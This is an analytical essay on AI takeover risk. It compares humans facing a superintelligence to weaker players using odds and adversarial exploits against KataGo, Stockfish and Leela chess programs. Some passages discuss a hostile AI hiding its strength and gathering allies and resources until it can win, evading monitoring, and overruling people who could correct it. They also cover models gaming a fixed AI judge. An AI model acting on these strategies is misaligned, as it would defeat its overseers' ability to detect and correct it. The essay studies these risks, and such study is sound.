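Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for another year. For the second, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might explain why it misreads a large ring, so the researchers trained a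 Go program from scratch using a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

In each case they then trained an attacker against the defended program. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of its target's.

| Target | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
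| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The 10% in the first row is a later estimate for the attacker that Wang and colleagues put at 14%.)

The May 2024 network did worse than its predecessor, although it had trained longer on ring positions. The two networks faced different attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra training did harm, but that training clearly hadn't solved the problem. The transformer's attacker seems to have needed a lot of computing relative to its target, because its total includes the original attacker's training and the transformer took little computing to train. The attacker's additional training took less computing than the transformer's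 own training.

The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The December 2023 network would give away two stones as if it could capture back, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 simulations. The nine rounds of training also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022. A human amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

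A network that combines both types has done better on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this design to cut losses to the original attacker from 70% to 24%. They tested it in 720 games from 24 openings that already contained rings, and they didn't train a new attacker against it. KataGo's 2023 repair also looked good until someone trained a new attacker to beat it.

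KataGo has since changed design. Its training log records that stronger transformer networks came out in July 2026 and that practice games began switching to them in late August. The log contains no results against attackers. The failure of the earlier transformer suggests that the change of design won't be enough by itself, although the new networks are much stronger and were trained on far more data. Every defence that these researchers tested against a newly trained attacker has failed, but most made the attack harder.

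### What such a flaw is worth in a conflict

The attacker was much worse at Go than KataGo and beat it anyway, so step 6 is not always true. People facing a superintelligence might likewise win by finding something it gets badly wrong, even if it was better than them at nearly everything else.

But the attacker had advantages that people in a real conflict would probably lack. It could lose any number of games without consequence, and KataGo never changed in response. Training the attacker took the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor. Human players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. If each random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a flaw, three million attempts have a 95% chance of finding it, while ten attempts have a one-in-100,000 chance. Training is far more efficient than random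 search, but it still requires a great many failures.

People have used the ring attack against several other strong Go programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code isn't public. Someone could therefore look for flaws in an open system and try them on a closed one that learned in a similar way. The attacking program won only 6% of games against one unfamiliar opponent and 3.5% against another, but people who understood the attack could adapt it to other programs.

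The nine rounds of training suggest that speed of adaptation matters more. Each side could generally beat earlier versions of the other, so the advantage tended to go to whichever had trained last. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same took little compute. KataGo doesn't remember previous games, so it can lose the same way twice in a row. A superintelligence that could retrain itself, or search copies of itself for flaws before anyone else did, might well adapt faster than its human opponents.

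Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually fragile. They suggest that training a program against varied opponents, rather than only against itself, might leave fewer such weaknesses.

### The positions Stockfish misjudges

A flaw is useful to an opponent only if it does enough damage and the opponent can trigger it. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, has a well-known weakness that helps people very little. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of a fortress, a position in which one side has more pieces but no way to break through. A person can see that White's extra rooks achieve nothing and that Black can move the king back and forth until the game is drawn. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the rules allow a draw, after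 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Stockfish is rated about 3,700, and the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882. The two figures come from different pools of players, but if the gap is roughly right, even the best human player should score only about one point in a hundred games. To exploit Stockfish's blind spot, that player would have to survive long enough to build a fortress, and would then only draw. In Go, the ring attack turns a game that KataGo is winning into a loss, and an expert can do this in game after game.

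The blind spot has lasted for much the same reason as KataGo's. A reader of the post explains that every change to Stockfish must pass a series of test games between versions of the program, and that code to detect fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. Stockfish's average strength keeps rising despite the blind spot, and version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points in tests against version 17.

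### The same flaws in a system that works for people

Hidden flaws might help people defeat a hostile system, but they would also make a helpful one less reliable. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% in positions where an amateur can see that its stones are in danger. Such overconfidence is especially worrying because a machine in the off-switch game may stop deferring to people once it is sure enough of its plan. A machine that was as confident and as badly mistaken about what people want would overrule the person who could have corrected it.

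Flaws of this kind also matter when one AI system judges another. Like Wang and colleagues' attacker, a model that trains on a fixed judge's ratings makes a huge number of attempts against an opponent that doesn't change. DeepSeek limited its use of such ratings for this reason. A better judge might not solve the problem, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attacker beat it. Developers can retrain the judge whenever a new trick appears, but after nine rounds of similar retraining, KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, even when it ran 65,536 simulations per move.

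## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for fewer resources

A less skilled side can also win without finding a hidden flaw, if it starts with a large enough advantage. People would enter a conflict with an AI system holding nearly all the world's factories, power stations and weapons, so step 6 depends partly on how much of that advantage superior skill could overcome. Chess has an old practice of setting skill against resources, called giving odds. When two players are badly matched, the stronger one starts without some pieces, such as the queen in queen odds.

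### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played full-strength Stockfish 14 at various odds. titotal, who later criticised the AI 2027 forecasts, has a rating of about 1100 on the international scale, while Stockfish's is an estimated 3549. In a normal game, titotal's calculated chance of winning was one in 1.3 million, and probably lower in practice.

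Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's advantage in points | Games | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | 50% |
| Rook | 15% | about 50 | 2% |
| Knight | 8% | a few | none |

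titotal avoided risks and traded pieces at every opportunity. With the queen missing, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

By the usual points, a rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops, but Stockfish did far better without the rook than without the bishops. A rook normally stays in its corner until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates the value of a missing piece at the start of a game as 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. By that count the two bishops are worth 7, almost as much as the queen, which fits titotal's results better. Four games are too few to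 establish a rate of 50%, though.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, because the amateur could not expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can expect to win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they could turn every army in the world against a system that still relied on them for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI that people controlled might also help them defeat a more intelligent one.

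In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, Sanders reaches a similar conclusion about AlphaZero by calculation. He puts AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and a pawn at about 200 points, and estimates that the program would play at about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it almost every time. But Sanders would bet his life savings that, in a fair match, AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters together won one.

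### Programs that play for mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. That works when the sides are equal. When it is a queen down, it is losing against perfect play whatever it does, so it tends to pick moves that postpone defeat. In the discussion under titotal's post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* on the forum LessWrong, one player complains that Stockfish's king often runs away from a lost endgame to delay checkmate, which makes the win easier.

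Suppose a program that is a queen down can play either a quiet move or a trap. The quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning, whatever the reply. The correct reply to the trap reduces its chance to 2%, but a natural-looking mistake raises it to 60%. Against a perfect opponent the quiet move is better. If the opponent makes the mistake 20% of the time, the trap is worth

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%

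The trap is the better choice whenever the mistake is more than about 5% likely. Stockfish would never play it.

Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, have built versions for odds games, in which the program starts with fewer pieces. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker, and then trained networks for odds games. One developer explains in the discussion with Kaufman that a network trains by playing a piece down against other networks that imitate people. It learns strong play for its own side and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people tend to miss. Kaufman says this took between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network, starting from networks that already played well.

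The search also had to change. In AlphaZero's search, the simulations increasingly concentrate on the opponent's best reply, so a deeper search finds the answer to every trap and rejects the trap. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) lets the simulations explore the opponent's replies normally at first, then fixes the share that goes to each reply. If 20% of the early simulations chose a mistaken reply, 20% of the later ones do too, while the program keeps improving its own moves. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

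| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the program worse at beating a fallible opponent. Joshi's version kept improving as computation increased, and it gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

### Leela against strong players

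Grandmasters used to do well against chess programs when they had an extra knight. In three such matches, an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the first specially trained version of Leela then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

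Hikaru Nakamura, who had complained about AlphaZero's hardware in 2017, lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds, 14–2. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected a missing rook to make more of a difference than it did, but he lost the match at rook odds too, 9.5–4.5. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objects that blitz proves little because people make simple oversights when they have only a few minutes. In the same exchange, Kaufman (2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*) accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at slow time limits, but says that it is hard to get titled players to play long games for small prizes, and that long games make it easier to cheat undetected.

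Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 slower games, played on 29 November 2025, in which Leela started without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer that ran up to twelve games at once. The players' average rating was 2166, far above an ordinary club player's. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. It did better against titled players, winning 9, drawing 5 and losing 3, for a rating of 2417. Leela tends to accept an early draw by repetition if the game is going badly, and the weaker players were more willing to take one.

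Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela kept the positions complicated until the losing players overlooked something, often when they were short of time. The winners simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the result. Most of the winners at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, so they may have been stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's result a little more impressive.

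In blitz without a rook, Leela had by then won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman's "several hundred" was about right, and the gap shows how much extra thinking time helps people.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, who is rated above 2700 at blitz, then lost on his first day but went on to win the prize with a total score of 20–14. On 21 March Kaufman opened a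 second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

These results undermine titotal's figure for the queen. The LessWrong discussion quotes a March 2025 estimate by Kaufman that a player needs a blitz rating of about 2550 on the website Lichess to break even with Leela at queen odds. titotal's rating was 1200. The Elo formula implies that a player with that rating would score about one point in 2,400 games. The formula is unreliable over so large a gap, and titotal would do better with more time, but he could not win 90% of the games. Sanders's estimate of 1500 for AlphaZero without a queen also looks too low for a program designed to play at odds. According to Lc0, a person now has to be close to international master strength, or roughly 2400, to hold Leela at queen odds in blitz.

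### Why enough material still wins

Leela has moved the limit that titotal found, but a limit remains. Graham Laight points out in the discussion with Kaufman that a person who plays well wins with a queen against a knight. Leela can therefore win or draw only if the person makes a mistake, and its skill consists of making mistakes more likely.

That depends on how many difficult decisions the person has to make. Suppose a winning player needs 70 more moves to finish the game and has a fixed chance on each move of making a mistake that gives up the win. (Beating Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than 70 moves on average.) If the chance is 1% per move, the player avoids such a mistake for all 70 moves 49% of the time. At 3% this falls to 12%, and at 0.1% it rises to 93%. Real moves are not equally difficult, but the calculation shows why an extra second per move helped, and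 why it helps to trade pieces, which shortens the game and makes each decision simpler.

Even a beginner can beat Leela, a superhuman chess engine, if it starts with enough pieces missing. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts Leela's results at larger odds, a reader who had played about 15 normal games of chess describes beating it on the ninth attempt when it lacked both bishops and both knights. Late in such a game, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check every one. Searching moves better than a human gives little advantage when there are so few to search. The same is true of noughts and crosses, where any careful adult can draw with any machine.

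Nobody knows where the limit for chess will settle. "We keep blowing by what we thought those limits were!" Kaufman wrote in 2025. But the Lc0 project estimates that at slow time limits, an international master rated 2400 should hold their own against Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster at knight odds. In Go, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 with only two extra stones and plenty of time. Step 6 is therefore false if it means that the more skilled side wins from any starting position.

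### How a real conflict would differ

titotal acknowledged that the experiment reveals very little about what would count as an extra queen against a real AI. It would have to be much more than 30% more people, because generals have won battles against far larger armies. Several features of chess also favour the side with more pieces.

| | In chess | In a conflict with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
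| Information | Both sides see the whole board | Either side can hide its strength and its plans |
| Start | Both know that the game has begun | One side may not know there is a conflict |
| Allies | None | People may help the AI, and other AI systems may help people |
| Persuasion | Pieces never change sides | Soldiers, officials and engineers can |
| Technology | Each piece's moves are fixed | Research can produce new weapons and defences |
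| Speed | The players take turns | The faster side can act many times before the other responds |
| Defeat | The loser can play again | A loss of control may be permanent |

The AI's ability to hide matters most to titotal's argument, which assumes that people discover the AI early. Critics on LessWrong reply that an intelligent system in a weak position would act as a sensible person would, cooperating, making allies and gathering resources until it could expect to win a war. Whether it could do so unnoticed depends on how well people monitor it. The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence on this, because the models did not try to hide them, but Anthropic still took months to find one.

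People are also slower. In Jerusalem, Leela thought for a few seconds and then waited, sometimes for many minutes, for its opponent to reply. In a real conflict, an AI would not have to wait, so Leela's blitz results may be the better comparison for events that move quickly, such as an attack on computer networks. The slow games are a better comparison for anything that involves building factories, since construction takes time for both sides.

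Unlike a chess player, an AI system can also be copied. A reply to an essay on the limits of superintelligence describes a hypothetical future AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking at 100 times human speed and controlling robots. That would reverse the imbalance in numbers, but the copies would need computers, electricity and robots, which people own at the start. The AI would have to acquire these, or people would have to provide them for other reasons. Ownership may matter little if an AI system already operates the machines. Companies that use AI agents to run their software and make purchases are giving those agents some control over resources that still legally belong to people.

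The chess results may exaggerate the danger because Leela had so much practice. Its developers gave it hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of people, and it has since played over a million games on Lichess. No AI system can practise taking over the world that often, so its first attempt might resemble Stockfish's performance at queen odds more than Leela's. But specialised practice isn't essential. Nakamura once played a series of fast online games in which he gave away his queen early every time, and he still reached a rating of 2500 on the site he was using. He already understood the mistakes people make at chess, and a system that had learned from human writing might understand much about the mistakes people make elsewhere.

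The last row of the table affects how to interpret titotal's 90% figure. A player who wins nine games out of ten has mastered queen odds, but a civilisation that survived each conflict with probability 0.9 would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

### Limits to prediction

Another objection is that a superintelligence would have less of an advantage outside games because the world is too unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, base this on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical averages for the place.

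If an error doubles every d days, reducing the initial error by a factor of k extends the forecast by

d × log₂(k) days

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by 40. More intelligence can improve the measurements and the model, but each extra day multiplies the required precision by the same factor, and quantum uncertainty eventually prevents further improvement. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over a long period.

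The mathematics is sound, and it rules out a superintelligence that foresees everything. Several readers reply that power depends more on steering events than on predicting them. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it where the flippers can reach it. People deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. Leela can't predict which mistake its opponent will make, but it steers towards positions where some mistake is likely, then responds to whatever happens.

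To steer something, an AI has to stay in contact with it. One reader concludes that if a manipulator had to keep intervening because human minds are chaotic, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo its influence. This would protect few people, since most depend on the networks an AI could use to reach them. Other readers note that people manipulate one another all the time without predicting anybody's behaviour in detail.

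### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI systems may far surpass people in many fields. But they doubt that this would bring a decisive advantage at long-term strategy, the skill an AI would need to take control. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, whose results people can judge on their own merits, from long-term goals, such as running a company well for ten years. An AI system with long-term goals would face people who have powerful short-term AI systems as engineers, programmers and advisers. People could, for example, use those systems to make software provably secure against intrusion, which would also protect them from human criminals.

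Barak and Edelman's first reason is that extra cognitive skill becomes less valuable as plans get longer, because chaotic events disrupt even the best plan. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, or about 3 standard deviations above average.

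The same data can support the opposite conclusion, because scores rise with company size. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, and those of companies with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above. Boards also choose leaders for contacts, ambition and other qualities that these tests don't measure, and all their candidates are human. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a mind far outside the human range could do in the job.

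Barak and Edelman's second reason is that it is hard to train a program on long tasks. If the program gets its reward only at the end, and each step has some chance of ruining the attempt, very few attempts earn any reward. With a 1% chance of failure per step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. They wrote in the days of GPT-3, and developers have since reduced the problem for tasks that take hours by starting, as DeepSeek did, from models that already succeed some of the time. It is still serious for plans that take years.

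An agent could also pursue a distant aim through a series of short tasks, checking the result of each and revising the plan, as competent people do. It wouldn't need to work out the whole plan in one brilliant calculation. A reader of the essay adds that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most elaborate plans fail doesn't rule out success.

The comparison with assisted people is the most valuable part of Barak and Edelman's argument, because people facing a superintelligence would have AI help of their own. Its weakness is the assumption that the assistants will only do short-term tasks. Companies have been giving AI agents longer tasks as fast as the agents can manage them. Chess is also a discouraging precedent. Barak and Edelman themselves note that major tournaments for teams of people and programs seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because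 the people no longer contributed anything.

### Intelligence and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power and attribute human power to tools, a view that history gives some support. Barak and Edelman point out that people today have much the same brains as hunter-gatherers, yet the scientific revolution helped multiply economic output about 10,000-fold. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more knowledge, not because he was cleverer. By this reasoning, an AI system with a better mind but no laboratories, factories or money would have little power.

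That is less reassuring about an AI system connected to the internet, which can use the tools that people have already built. Tools can also be used against the people who invented them, or by others for their own ends. Europeans used gunpowder, a Chinese invention, to conquer much of the world.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, the outcome therefore depends largely on what people allow AI systems to control. A chess player who starts without a queen can get one back only by moving a pawn across the board while the opponent tries to stop it. AI developers and their customers, however, voluntarily give agents bank accounts, passwords and laboratory equipment because this makes the agents more useful.
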